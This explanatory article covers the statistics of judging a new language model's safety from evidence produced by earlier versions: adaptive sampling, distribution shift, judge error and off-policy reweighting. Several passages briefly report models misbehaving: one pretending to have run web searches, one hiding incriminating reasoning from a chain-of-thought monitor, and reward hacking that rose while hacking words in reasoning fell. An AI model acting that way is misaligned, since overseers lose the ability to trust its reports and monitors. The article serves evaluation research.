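# Drawing valid safety conclusions from data gathered by earlier model versions

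## What goes wrong when earlier models produced the evidence?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, replace them with new versions every few months. Before each release, the company has to judge how safe the new version is, including how often it will give dangerous instructions or delete files without being asked. Few people have used the new version yet, so much of the evidence comes from earlier ones. Testers take inputs from old conversations and hard cases from old failures, and they use old monitoring records to learn what misbehaviour looks like. Reusing this material takes little effort and is often unavoidable. But the old version's behaviour helped determine which evidence exists, which violates an assumption of the usual statistical formulas.

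### The setting

Suppose a developer released version 1 of a model six months ago. The developer has logged the model's conversations, run an automatic monitor over them and paid testers to make the model fail. Version 2 has just finished training, and before releasing it the developer wants to know in how many of every 100,000 real conversations it will misbehave. That rate is the *target quantity*. Version 1, whose use produced the records, is the *logging model*, and version 2 is the *candidate model*.

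*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, OpenAI cut old conversations off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply, a method called *replay*. The paper distinguishes two rates. For a given kind of misbehaviour, r(X) is how often model X does it in real use after release, and r(X → Y) is how often X does it when continuing conversations that users had with the older model Y. The developer wants to know r(X) but can measure only r(X → Y) before release, and the two can differ however carefully it measures.

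An estimate can be wrong because of chance or because of the method used. If a developer counts cases of misbehavior in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, another random 10,000 would give a slightly different count. *Variance* measures how widely such repeated estimates scatter, and *bias* is the difference between their average and the true value. If the model misbehaves mostly at night and the developer checks only conversations from office hours, the estimates will be consistently too low, and averaging them will not correct the error.

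A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that allows for chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, or 0.063%. A standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.09%. The "95%" means that if many people repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. *Interval coverage* is the percentage that actually do. If the method is biased, coverage can drop to 60%, or to 0%, while every interval is still labelled "95%".

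### How version 1 shapes the evidence

Version 1 affects the evidence about version 2 by influencing which inputs users send, which records get labeled, which test cases developers keep, and what material version 2 learns from.

Users come first, because people learn what a model handles well and word their requests to suit it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with image generators. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture, some with DALL-E 2 and some with the more capable DALL-E 3, and the DALL-E 3 users came closer to it. But when the researchers fed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3, only about half of the improvement appeared. The other half had come from people writing different prompts for the better model. The experiment concerned picture quality and had nothing to do with safety,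 but a log of version 1's conversations has the same limitation: it holds what people asked version 1. (Logs are also narrower than real use for reasons unrelated to the model. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and they left out business customers and anything with a file attached.)

A label records a person's or program's judgment of whether a response was harmful. Human labels are expensive, so developers tend to collect them for responses that an automatic system has already flagged. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and elsewhere attacked four models and ran an automatic judge over the outputs. They had people label only the outputs the judge marked as harmful, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Such *selective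 labels* show how many of the flagged outputs were harmless, but not how many harmful outputs the judge missed.

Developers also keep the cases that went badly and rerun them on each new version. OpenAI built some of its test sets from conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and another from prompts that attacking programs had written to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these sets do not represent average traffic. It also says the lower scores of its two older models on the attack prompts are to be expected, because the attackers designed those prompts to beat earlier models. Astra's higher score on that set therefore reflects the choice of prompts as well as any gain in safety.

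Old failures are also useful for training. If version 2 was trained on the attacks that beat version 1, a test made of similar attacks partly measures how well version 2 learned to resist those attacks in particular. To guard against this with Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each of those attack tests from an attacking program that had supplied no training data, but the other half lacked this safeguard.

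A single discovery can spread through all four routes. For example, a user might find that version 1 will explain how to forge a prescription if the request is written as a scene from a play. Other users copy the trick, the monitor flags some of their conversations, and reviewers label them. The developer adds the play to its test set and trains version 2 to refuse it. Version 2 then passes the test. It might still fail if someone presented the same request as a translation exercise, which nobody needed to try on version 1 because the play worked.

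### Adaptive sampling, distribution shift and measurement change

Evidence from earlier models can be faulty because of adaptive sampling, distribution shift or measurement change. It is better to distinguish these faults than to call them all "biased data", as people often do, because a remedy for one can leave the others uncorrected.

*Adaptive sampling*, or adaptive data collection, means that earlier results influence what somebody samples, labels or keeps next. It can distort the evidence even if version 2 is an exact copy of version 1 with the same users. Statisticians know the problem from medicine. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes sequential clinical trials, which first divide patients among several treatments and may then steer later patients towards the treatments that look promising. Online companies do something similar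 when they test variants of a product on their customers, often with a *bandit algorithm*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them with unknown payouts has to choose which to play on each pull. A bandit algorithm is a rule for making that choice. It uses the results so far to shift trials towards the options that look best, usually while still trying the others occasionally. The crudest rule, called greedy, always picks the option with the highest average so far.

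Safety testers look for failures in much the same way. *CART* (2026), short for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, is a recent example. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *CART*, one model attacks, another judges the outcome, and those judgments guide the next attacks, so a different pair of models can lead the search to different evidence. This is a good way to find failures, but the percentage of attacks that succeed is harder to interpret because it depends on where the search went as well as on the model under test.

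*Distribution shift* means that the cases in the record differ from the cases that version 2 will meet or produce. It can cause errors even if the developer kept all of version 1's conversations and labelled them perfectly. Sometimes the shift comes from changes in the users, for which Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons. It can also come from the model itself. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search, which Williams and colleagues class as a new form of misbehaviour. Earlier models' replies could not have shown how common it would be.

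*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an automated search for prompts that made each of four generations of Google's Gemma models produce harmful output. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts that worked on one generation worked on another. Gemma 3 produced harmful output more often than Gemma 2 in every run of the search, though the ranking is tentative because there were only three runs per model. A developer who had tested Gemma 3 only on the prompts that had worked on Gemma 2 would have seen very little of this harmful output.

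Much of the relevant statistics was developed for online advertising and recommendation, where companies have long wanted to judge a new ranking rule from the old rule's data. Williams and colleagues take their framing from a 2013 paper on advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues. Live trials have a similar problem. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) point out that when a platform tries a new algorithm on a small share of its users, the old algorithm still governs what creators make, what becomes popular and what data the new one trains on. They describe a thumbnail redesign that had no significant effect in trials but a positive one after launch, and suggest that creators may have adapted their images once the format was in wide use.

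*Measurement change* means that the same detector gives different results for the same behaviour. It can mislead a developer even if version 2 receives the same requests as version 1 and misbehaves as often. The detector is commonly another language model acting as a judge, and its accuracy can depend heavily on which model's answers it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Differences like this can make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that makes the wrong ranking appear conclusive.

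A judge does less harm when its error rates are the same for both versions. In the main example of *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (2026), the judge correctly labels 90% of positive cases and 95% of negative ones for both systems, which shrinks the measured difference to 0.85 of its true size without changing its direction. If the error rates differ between the systems, the measured difference is no longer a fixed multiple of the true one, and a difference can appear where none exists.

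On the same 54,218 tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 severe flags and Astra received 34. OpenAI based these flags on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. The drop may therefore reflect both better behaviour and less revealing reasoning, and OpenAI gives no breakdown. Some of the improvement in behaviour is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests of office and browser work that counted outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data, at 3.4% against 18.8%.

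Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (earning a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking vocabulary in its reasoning fell by 61%, so a monitor that looked for those words would have recorded an improvement.

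### Why more of the same data does not help

More data reduces variance, which is sometimes what a developer needs. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. A larger sample is an obvious response. But more data doesn't correct bias, because each new record has the same fault.

In a hypothetical case of measurement change, version 2 misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations, and the detector never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the cases. In 10,000 conversations, there will be about ten cases and five flags. A standard 95% interval from five flags runs from roughly 0.02% to 0.12%, which contains the true rate only because it is so wide. Over many studies of that size, about 73% of the intervals would contain the true rate. If the developer checks a million conversations instead, it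 gets about 500 flags, and the interval narrows around the wrong rate, running from 0.046% to 0.054%. Practically none of the intervals from studies of this larger size would contain the true rate.

Collecting more data may not remove the bias from adaptive sampling either. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the average for the best option was too low under the greedy rule, and the error levelled off instead of disappearing with more rounds. Even under a more careful bandit algorithm, weaker options could stay underestimated for a long time. Under distribution shift, another million conversations with version 1 only describe version 1's users more precisely. Zheng and Zhao define the bias in their trials as the gap between the effect in a small trial and the effect of a full launch. A longer trial at the same small share of traffic only improves the measurement of the small-trial effect.

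It helps to choose conversations at random regardless of earlier results, use recent conversations instead of old ones, and have people label version 2's own replies. But collecting enough of this data takes a lot of work. At the rate in the invented case, a thousand randomly chosen replies from version 2 would contain about one instance of misbehaviour, which is far too few to test a detector. This is much of the reason developers use flagged records and old failures.

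## Why can an ordinary average mislead after adaptive sampling?

Adaptive sampling can find failures much more efficiently. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) took safety prompts that had produced no failure in five attempts and ranked them by how likely they seemed to fail on further attempts. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures observed in a Qwen model and 18.7% of those in a Gemma model, while a random 10% would have contained about 10%. But when a case's earlier results decide how many attempts it gets, dividing its failures by its attempts can give a misleading failure rate.

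### Repeating only the failures

Suppose a tester sorts harmful requests into 1,000 categories, and the model fails (gives a harmful answer) on 10% of attempts in each category. The tester tries each category once, then tries it again only if the model failed the first time, perhaps to check that the failure wasn't a fluke.

About 900 categories pass the first attempt and go into the record with a failure rate of 0%. The other 100 get a second attempt. About 90 of them pass it, which gives them a rate of 50%, and about 10 fail again, which gives them 100%. The average of the 1,000 category rates is then (900 × 0% + 90 × 50% + 10 × 100%) / 1,000, or 5.5%. For a true failure rate p, the expected category average is

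p(1 − p) × ½ + p² × 1 = p(1 + p)/2,

which is only a little more than half of p when failures are rare. A category that failed through bad luck gets a chance to improve its record, but a category that passed through good luck never gets a chance to spoil it.

The same data give the right answer if the tester pools all the attempts, because 110 failures in 1,100 attempts is exactly 10%. Each attempt was a fair draw from the model's behaviour. Averaging within categories first distorted the result, because it halves the weight of a first failure and leaves a first pass at full weight.

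Pooling works here only because every category has the same failure rate. If half the categories never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, the true average is still 10%, but the pooled rate is 10.9% because the failure-prone categories receive more attempts. If the tester responds to a first failure with 100 further attempts instead of one, the pooled rate is 19.1%. Counting only first attempts would give 10% in both cases, but it would discard all the data from later attempts.

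### When promising options get more samples

Nie and colleagues proved that this kind of underestimate is general. Their theorem concerns a rule that decides which of a set of options to sample next. The options could be medical treatments, categories of attack or versions of a model. The theorem requires two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that if the rule would pick an option given its average so far, it would also pick that option if the average were higher and everything else were the same. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the rule does not pick an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, Exploit is enough. Under these conditions, at any round fixed in advance, the expected average of every option is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if the option's results do not affect how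 often the rule samples it.

The proof follows one option while holding the results of the others fixed. If the option's average is too high by chance, the rule samples it more, and the new results tend to pull the average back down towards the true value. If the average is too low by chance, the rule samples the option less, so the error tends to persist.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact expression for the size of the error:

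bias = −Cov(average, number of samples) / expected number of samples.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when a high average tends to go with a large number of samples. In the repeated-failures example, it is 0.0495, and the expected number of attempts per category is 1.1. Dividing the first by the second and changing the sign gives a bias of −4.5 percentage points, the gap between 10% and 5.5%.

The bias is an average over many repetitions, so any single run can err in the other direction. Nie and colleagues simulated five options over 100 rounds. At least three of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the algorithm. Equal, non-adaptive sampling would have given 50%.

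In the theorem, a "good" result is whatever attracts more sampling, so the direction of the bias in a measured failure rate depends on whether failures or passes attract more tests. A red-teaming tester looks for failures, so failures attract more tests. The measured failure rates are then too low, and the model looks safer than it is. If a developer instead expands a model's deployment wherever its results look clean, the measured rate of clean responses is too low, so the measured failure rate is too high and the model looks more dangerous than it is. If the tester in the example had repeated only the categories that passed, the expected average would have been p(3 − p)/2, or 14.5%. An earlier model's record may well contain both kinds of data, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

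### Stopping early and picking the extreme

The theorem of Nie and colleagues covers the case where the analyst fixes in advance which option to report and when. Shin and colleagues objected that their paper's title, which claims negative bias in general, could mislead practitioners, who often use the data to choose when to stop and which option to report.

If a tester attacks each category until the model fails once and then moves on, the expected recorded failure rate for a category with true rate p is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p). When p is 10%, that is 25.6%. One category in ten fails at the first attempt and is recorded at 100%, and another 9% fail at the second and are recorded at 50%. A category that takes 40 attempts is recorded at 2.5%, which is too close to 10% to offset these high rates. Dividing total failures by total attempts gives 10% if all the categories are alike, since each failure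 takes ten attempts on average. But if half of them have a 5% failure rate and half 20%, this pooled rate is 8% against a true average of 12.5%, because the safer categories account for most of the attempts.

Even with a fixed number of attempts, reporting the category with the highest or lowest observed failure rate introduces a bias. If 20 categories all have a true failure rate of 10% and each gets 50 attempts, the highest observed rate will average 18.5% and the lowest 3.0%. The table compares these procedures, using a true failure rate of 10% for every category in every row.

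| What the tester does | Expected failure rate in the report |
|---|---|
| Makes a fixed number of attempts | 10% |
| Repeats a category once, only after a failure | 5.5% |
| Repeats a category once, only after a pass | 14.5% |
| Continues until the first failure | 25.6% |
| Reports the worst of 20 categories, 50 attempts each | 18.5% |
| Reports the best of 20 categories, 50 attempts each | 3.0% |

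Shin and colleagues explain the different directions of bias by the weight each result gets. In an average of N results, each result has a weight of 1/N. If a failure leads the tester to collect more results from the same category, N grows and that failure counts for less, so the average is too low. If a failure makes the tester stop, N stays small and the failure keeps a large weight, so the average is too high. If a category is reported only because of its failures, their weight rises from zero, so the average is again too high. A procedure that combines all three effects can be biased in either direction. For one such procedure, lil'UCB, which searches for the best option, they proved that the average of the option it reports is always biased upwards.

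Early stopping can also bias comparisons between models. Suppose a developer alternates tests between version 1 and version 2 and stops as soon as version 2 looks sufficiently better. Shin and colleagues simulated such a test with a limit of 200 observations. The average was too high for the option that had to pull ahead for the test to stop early, and too low for the other, even when the two options were identical. Their stopping rule was designed to keep false alarms at the chosen rate however early the test ended. A developer using it could therefore correctly conclude that version 2 is better but overestimate the difference.

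A stopping rule that looks neutral can still bias an average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests sampling each prompt only until its estimated failure rate settles, which typically took about 20 to 50 samples. Whether this creates a bias depends on how the tester defines "settled". If the tester uses the textbook standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average), a prompt with no failures so far has an estimated error of zero and looks settled immediately. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of producing no failures in 20 samples. A tester who stopped there would record its failure rate as 0% but keep sampling the prompts that had already failed, which would make rare failures look rarer than they are.

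The sign of the bias can also change when the analyst looks only at certain outcomes. Suppose a developer tests each category until its failure rate crosses an alarm line or the budget runs out. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the recorded rates are too high. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) shows that the averages are biased downwards among the categories that never crossed the line, because runs with an unlucky streak of failures have already left that group. These categories therefore tend to be less safe than they look. In an extreme case, the prompts that passed five attempts in a row had a recorded failure rate of 0%, but some of them failed when researchers tested them further.

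An analyst can cause a similar problem after all the data are in by going back to the moment when a running average was highest, for example by quoting the peak failure rate from an old monitoring log. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, call this "rewinding" and treat it as a separate source of bias.

### How large the bias is

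A bias matters less if it disappears as the data grow. Shin and colleagues show that an option's average converges to the true mean if the number of samples from that option grows without limit. Growth in the expected number of samples is not enough. In one of their examples, the algorithm permanently abandons an option if its first result is extreme. The expected number of samples keeps rising with the length of the experiment, but in some runs the average stays at that one extreme result. A tester who permanently drops every category that passes its first attempt creates the same problem.

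Better algorithms keep returning to options they have rarely sampled. One of the best known is UCB1, short for upper confidence bound. After t rounds, it scores each option by its average so far plus a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where n is the number of times it has sampled that option. It then picks the option with the highest score. An option with few samples gets a large bonus, so UCB1 eventually tries it again.

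Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out how much bias remains. They express it in standard errors, because a bias much smaller than the standard error does little harm. If m options tie for best and their results have standard deviation σ, then after T rounds the standardised bias of each is approximately

−(1 − 1/m) × σ / √(2 log T).

The bias shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/√log T, where T is the number of rounds. With three tied options and a standard deviation of 0.99, the formula gives a bias of 0.18 standard errors after 1,000 rounds and 0.13 after a million, so a thousand times as much data removes less than a third of the bias.

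Ties cause so much trouble because small chance differences decide which of the tied options UCB1 samples next, so an option's luck strongly affects how often it is sampled. UCB1 samples a clearly best option nearly all the time whatever its latest results, so the bias is negligible. For a clearly worse option with n samples, the bias falls in proportion to 1/n while the standard error falls only as 1/√n, so Wang and colleagues consider the small number of samples the bigger problem. That is reasonable for a given sample size, but UCB1 gives such an option so few samples (a number proportional to log T, where T is the total across all options) that its bias, measured in standard errors, falls only as 1/√log T.

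An error of this size can still affect a safety decision. Suppose testers score answers by how harmful they are and use UCB1 to steer testing towards the most harmful categories. Three categories tie for worst, each with a standard deviation of 0.99 and a true average exactly at the permitted limit. A developer who uses a standard 5% test to check whether one of them is below the limit will wrongly conclude that it is below in about 6.8% of cases after 1,000 rounds and about 6.6% after 10,000. The errors in the two tails of a two-sided interval nearly cancel, but a safety claim is usually one-sided because the developer wants to show that harm is below some level.

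UCB1 causes less bias when results are simply pass or fail. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the same formula gives a bias of only about 0.05 standard errors after 1,000 rounds. Larger errors come from cruder sampling rules, such as repeating only the failures or never returning to a category that passed.

A developer can reduce the bias by making the algorithm explore more. In the family of algorithms that Wang and colleagues studied, doubling the exploration bonus halves the standardised bias but quadruples the *regret*, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Exploring more means making more attempts in categories where the model seldom fails during red teaming, or giving more users a version that already looks worse during deployment.

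### When the average does not follow a bell curve

Correcting the bias would still leave a problem with the confidence interval. The standard 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the average of many independent results approximately follows. Zhang, Janson and Murphy proved in *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) that with common bandit algorithms, the difference between two options' averages may not follow a bell curve even in very large samples.

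They considered algorithms that collect results in batches. One is Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best. Suppose options A and B are equally good and the first batch is split evenly between them. By chance, one of them will come out slightly ahead. A larger batch makes this lead smaller, but it also makes the algorithm more confident about small leads, and these effects cancel. However large the first batch, the probability that the algorithm gives to A afterwards is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. (In practice, developers often set limits so that neither option is starved completely.)

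Chance results in the first batch therefore determine how much new data each option gets. If A starts poorly, it receives few new results and the poor start dominates its average, whereas a good start brings many new results that dilute it. This imbalance makes the distribution of the estimated difference lopsided or otherwise distorted, and larger batches do not restore the bell curve.

If one option is better, its share of the samples eventually becomes predictable and the usual approximation becomes valid. But for any batch size, a small enough gap between the options makes the approximation inaccurate. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 25 batches, standard 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time when the gap was small compared with the noise. A developer cannot easily rule out a gap this small, because the experiment is meant to measure the gap.

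In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (2021), Williams, Nogas and colleagues simulated experiments like those they had run in three university courses, where Thompson sampling chose which hints or explanations students saw. When two options were equally good, a standard test that should report a false difference 5% of the time did so up to 13% of the time. When the success rates were 45% and 55%, the chance of detecting the difference fell from 80% under equal random assignment to 56%, because too few participants received the weaker option. Reweighting the results using the algorithm's assignment probabilities reduced the bias in the averages, but only slightly changed how often the test gave a false alarm or missed a real difference.

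## Can an earlier model's logs be reweighted to evaluate a new model?

More ambitiously, the kind of reweighting that Williams, Nogas and colleagues tried can also be applied to records of one rule's decisions to estimate how another rule would have performed. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, a term from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the response is the action and the model is the policy. If the method worked well for text, a developer could estimate a new model's rate of harm from the old model's labelled conversations, without paying for new labels.

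### Weighting the old records

Suppose the old model received 1,000 dangerous requests, complied with 100 of them (10%) and refused the rest. Reviewers judged 30 of the 100 compliances harmful and the other 70 too vague or inaccurate to matter, so the old model's rate of harm was 3%. The new model complies with 50% of such requests. For simplicity, each model's probability of complying is the same for every request.

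The *importance weight* of a record is the new model's probability of giving the recorded response divided by the old model's. A compliance has a weight of 50/10, or 5, and a refusal has a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. The 30 harmful compliances therefore count as 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. This is correct because the new model complies half the time and 30% of compliances are harmful.

The calculation assumes that both models' compliant replies are equally likely to be harmful. If the new model knows more chemistry and 60% of its compliant replies are harmful, its true rate of harmful replies is 30%, but the weighted estimate is still 15%. The evaluator can't detect this error from the log, because it contains no replies from the new model. Treating each exact text as a separate action would avoid the assumption, since the same reply to the same prompt is usually equally harmful whichever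 model wrote it. The difficulty with this approach is that the two models will rarely write the same text.

### Four estimators

For each of n records, let x be the prompt, y the response, and h the label, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The weight is w = p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x). The *importance-weighted estimator* is

(1/n) Σ w h.

The reweighted estimate is correct on average under four conditions. First, the old model must have had some chance of giving any harmful response that the new model might give (*overlap*). Second, the probabilities used to compute the weights must be right. Third, the logged prompts must come from the same population that the new model will face. Fourth, harm must not depend on anything hidden that also influenced which response was logged. The old sampling probabilities may have changed in response to earlier results, as in a bandit experiment,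 provided the evaluator uses the probability in force when each response was sampled. A valid confidence interval then needs further adjustment.

The *self-normalised estimator* divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

Σ w h / Σ w.

It needs the same conditions. It has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, but its estimates always stay between 0% and 100%, which the first estimator's may not.

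A third approach avoids the old model's probabilities by training a predictor on the labelled records. Let q(x, y) be the predicted chance that response y to prompt x is harmful. The predicted rate for the new model on one prompt is Q(x) = Σ p_new(y | x) q(x, y), where the sum runs over all possible responses. The *outcome-prediction estimator*, also known as the direct method, is the average over prompts:

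(1/n) Σ Q(x).

The evaluator can't sum over every possible text, so they sample responses from the new model and average the predictions. The predictor has to be right on average for the new model's responses, even though it learned from the old model's. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a similar requirement. They used answers from a Llama 3.3 70B model to learn how a cheap judge's scores relate to reference scores from GPT-5. The relationship held on average for three other configurations, but for a model instructed to be unhelpful, the predicted quality was too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

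The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

(1/n) Σ [Q(x) + w (h − q(x, y))].

Suppose the predictor wrongly puts the chance of harm at 20% for every compliance and 0% for every refusal. Outcome prediction then gives 50% × 20%, or 10%. The logged compliances include 30 harms, 10 more than the 20 predicted. Those 10 extra harms, each with a weight of 5, add 50 to the count, or 5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 15%. If the predictor is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors cancel and the correction is zero.

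The table shows what each estimator gives when the predictor uses 20% instead of 30%, and when the evaluator believes the old model complied with one request in six instead of one in ten. The true rate is 15%.

| Estimator | Both right | Predictor wrong | Old probabilities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | 15% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Self-normalised | 15% | 15% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
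| Outcome-prediction | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Doubly robust | 15% | 15% | 15% | 13% |

### When the old model rarely did what the new one does

Now suppose the old model complied with only 0.1% of requests. A typical log of 1,000 prompts contains one compliance, with a weight of 500. The estimate is 50% if that compliance was harmful and 0% if it was harmless. The estimator is still unbiased, since the average over many such logs is 15%, but about 74% of the logs contain no harmful compliance and give an estimate of zero.

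*Effective sample size* is a common check for this problem. It is (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w is the weight on each sample, and it equals n when all the weights are the same. It is 360 for the log with 100 compliances and 4 for the log with one.

Even 360 is too high for the first log, because the formula ignores the labels. The weighted estimate from that log has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, about the same as an estimate from 175 labelled replies by the new model. All the harmful replies in the log have large weights, and the 900 refusals add little information about harm.

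Large weights can also produce impossible results. If the second log contained three compliances, all harmful, the importance-weighted estimate would be 150%. The self-normalised estimate would be 75%, possible but still far too high. Many analysts cap the weights to prevent such extremes, but capping them at 50 in this example would lower the average estimate from 15% to 1.5%, making the new model look ten times safer than it is.

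The doubly robust estimator does not fix weak overlap. About 37% of these logs contain no compliance, so they provide nothing to correct the predictor with. With such a log, an evaluator who started from the wrong prediction of 10% would report 10%. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves more generally that when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction almost vanishes and the predictor's bias remains. An occasional huge weight also makes the variance large.

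A cautious old model's log is therefore poorly suited to evaluating a less cautious successor. If the old model had complied with half the requests, its log would contain far more evidence about what compliance leads to.

### Why whole responses are harder

Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its importance weight is the product of the new-to-old probability ratios for each token. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token response, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or more than 17,000, and if it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 1/28,500.

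Differences between the models' token probabilities partly cancel when they vary in direction. If each token's ratio is independently 1.05 or 0.95 with equal chance, the effective sample size after 200 tokens is about 61% of the number of records. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, it falls to about 1/2,550 of the number of records, so a log of 1,000 answers of that length would have an effective sample size below one.

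Some logs have no usable weights. If the old model ran with its randomness switched off, it had a probability of 1 for the response it gave and 0 for every other response. Suppose it always complied with the same 100 requests and always refused the other 900. Each compliance has a weight of 0.5/1, and the estimated rate of harm is 1.5%. The new model's true rate could be 15% or much higher, because the log contains no compliances with the other 900 requests. One warning sign is that the average weight is 0.5, when it should be close to 1.

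Missing probabilities are another obstacle. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) treats it as a very mild assumption that a company can recover them, because it can keep the code of its old systems. Recovering them is harder with language models, especially when the evaluator uses the model through another company's service. Landesberg and Narayan tried to recompute the probabilities afterwards. They included a clone of the logging model with the same instructions, for which every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the log. They suspect the shortfall came from differences in how the text was split into tokens and from random variation in the service.

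The results were worse for models that differed. The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. For a larger Llama model, a version with changed instructions and the unhelpful model, the effective sample size was below 1%. The researchers then smoothed the weights, which raised it above 80%. But the importance-weighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs of models in the right order, when guessing would give 50%. Judging new responses from each model and calibrating the scores gave 94.4%, and a doubly robust method that added the old log gave 94.1%. (These are scores for general quality, with GPT-5 in place of human raters, so they do not show how well either approach would measure harm.)

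Smoothing failed because evening out the weights does not make old responses resemble new ones. Setting every weight to 1 gives the largest possible effective sample size, but the resulting estimate is just the old model's performance. A better check is the share of logged responses that look typical of the new model. Landesberg and Narayan count a response as typical if it meets a cut-off that 90% of the new model's own responses meet. For the three models that differed from the logging model, only 19% to 49% of logged responses met it. The researchers advise against relying on logs alone when the share is below 70%.

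Weights are easier to manage when the evaluator groups responses into a few choices. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) compared rules for when a health assistant should use a tool, such as web search, and whether it should answer briefly or in detail. They had not recorded the probabilities of these choices, so they estimated them from the logs. They also capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. On a combined score for satisfaction and tool success, always using a tool did best, scoring 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one, but it appeared to harm some groups of users. With seven users and 280 rated turns, the 95% interval for always using a tool ran from 0.001 to 0.524.

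In that study, the same model wrote the text under every rule, so it was reasonable to assume that "uses web search" meant much the same thing throughout. A new model version changes both the choice and the text that follows it. Grouping responses to restore overlap therefore requires assuming that changes in the text within a group do not matter, as in the example where all compliances were equally harmful.

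### Pooling several versions

Logs from several earlier versions may overlap better with the new model's behavior than logs from one, because one version may have produced outputs that another never did. But pooling the weighted records can make the estimate worse. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with two logs of one record each. The new system chooses the better of two outputs 80% of the time, while the first old system chose it 20% of the time and the second 90%. Using both records with their separate weights gives the estimate a variance of 64.27, and discarding the first system's record reduces it to 4.27.

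One remedy is to divide by the average probability across all the old versions, weighted by the size of their logs:

w = p_new(y | x) / p_average(y | x).

Suppose the developer has 1,000 records from the version that complied with 10% of requests and 1,000 from the version that complied with 0.1%. With separate weights, adding the second log raises the standard error from 2.7 percentage points to 13.8, because each of the rare compliances in that log has a weight of 500. The shared formula uses the two versions' average probability of complying, 5.05%, so every compliance has a weight of 9.9 and the standard error is 2.7 points. The second log still adds almost no information, but it no longer makes the estimate less precise. The shared formula also relaxes the overlap condition, because each response has to be possible under at least one version rather than both.

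Agarwal and colleagues also tried keeping the separate weights and giving the noisier log less influence. In their example, the variance was 4.19, compared with 12.43 for the shared formula, but in other cases the shared formula did better. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) resolved the choice in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* by proving that a doubly robust estimator using the average probability reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples, provided its predictor becomes accurate as the data grow. Knowing which version produced each record does not lower that minimum.

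### When users choose the model

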